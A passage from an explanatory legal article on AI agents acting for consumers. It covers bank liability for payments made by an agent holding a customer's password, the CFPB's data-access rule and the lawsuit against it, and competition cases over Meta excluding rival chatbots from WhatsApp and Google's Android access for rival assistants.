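In the last case, the customer could argue that the stranger caused the transfer and that she never gave him access to anything. The bank could reply that he never had her password, and that the agent she gave it to made the payment. Both arguments are plausible, but the law requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Regulation E also doesn't let a bank increase the customer's liability because she was careless.

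Under JPMorgan's terms for 2027, a customer authorizes everything her agent does, but the Act invalidates any agreement to waive her rights under it. For ordinary mistakes by an agent that has her password, the terms seem to add little to what Regulation E already provides. They couldn't make her pay for a theft that the Act treats as unauthorized, or stop her from withdrawing the agent's permission by telling the bank.

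### A right to one's own bank data

A customer wouldn't need to share her password if the bank had to give her agent a safer way to access her account. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give consumers their own account data on request. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this. The rule would have made banks share balances, transactions and upcoming bills, free of charge, with companies their customers chose. Those companies could have taken only the data they reasonably needed, and customers would have had to renew their permission every year.

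Banks sued the same day. The CFPB later decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025, before the first deadline for banks, a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing it until the reconsideration was finished. The dispute matters to JPMorgan's customers because the bank was already charging companies such as Plaid for data that the 2024 rule would have made free.

In August 2025 the CFPB also asked for views on who may request data on a customer's behalf. The Dodd-Frank Act counts "an agent, trustee, or representative" as the consumer, but in law an agent is normally a person or company with a duty to the person it represents. If the CFPB required such a duty, Meta might have to accept more responsibility before Muse could use the customer's right to request data. OpenClaw, which has no company behind it, might not qualify, although the customer could still request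 the data herself and give it to OpenClaw.

Even the 2024 rule would not have solved the problem of the electricity bill. It covered the account details people need to set up a payment, but didn't require banks to let an agent log in and send money. It also let banks refuse access over genuine security concerns. JPMorgan's policy of letting agents read but not pay would therefore probably have been lawful under it, provided the bank met the rule's conditions for read access.

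### Shutting rivals out of WhatsApp and Android

American antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with its competitors, so Amazon has a good deal of freedom to favor its own assistant, Rufus. European law is stricter with dominant companies and examines their reasons for excluding rivals more directly than the CFAA does.

In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp's business service that banned other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot by 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said that chatbots were straining systems it had not designed for them. That could be true, but limiting the number of messages or raising the price would have eased the strain without singling out assistants that compete with Meta's.

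In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots in Italy while it investigated whether Meta had abused its dominant position. The authority feared that the market might change permanently before the investigation ended. The European Commission opened its own case the same month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order a similar suspension. In March, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back in for a year for a fee, though a high enough fee could still keep them out.

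Amazon had failed to convince the Ninth Circuit that it faced irreparable harm from agents, whereas the Italian authority accepted that excluding them might irreparably harm competition. The facts of the cases also differ. ChatGPT on WhatsApp only answered people who wrote to it, and it couldn't read their other chats. An agent that used a person's whole WhatsApp account would raise the privacy concerns that led Signal to block screenshots, which would give Meta a better reason to refuse it.

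Android raises that problem more sharply. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies' services free access to the same Android features its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how this requirement applies to AI, including the features available to Gemini. Such proceedings end in binding instructions to the company. Equal access could let a rival assistant read the screen or act in other apps wherever Gemini can.

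That would give users more choice, but it would also give broad powers to more companies, some of them less careful than Google. The Act lets Google take measures to protect the operating system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and Google has to justify them. A requirement that every assistant, including Gemini, ask before it reads a message from another app might well meet that standard, but a rule that only Gemini may read messages would be much harder to defend.
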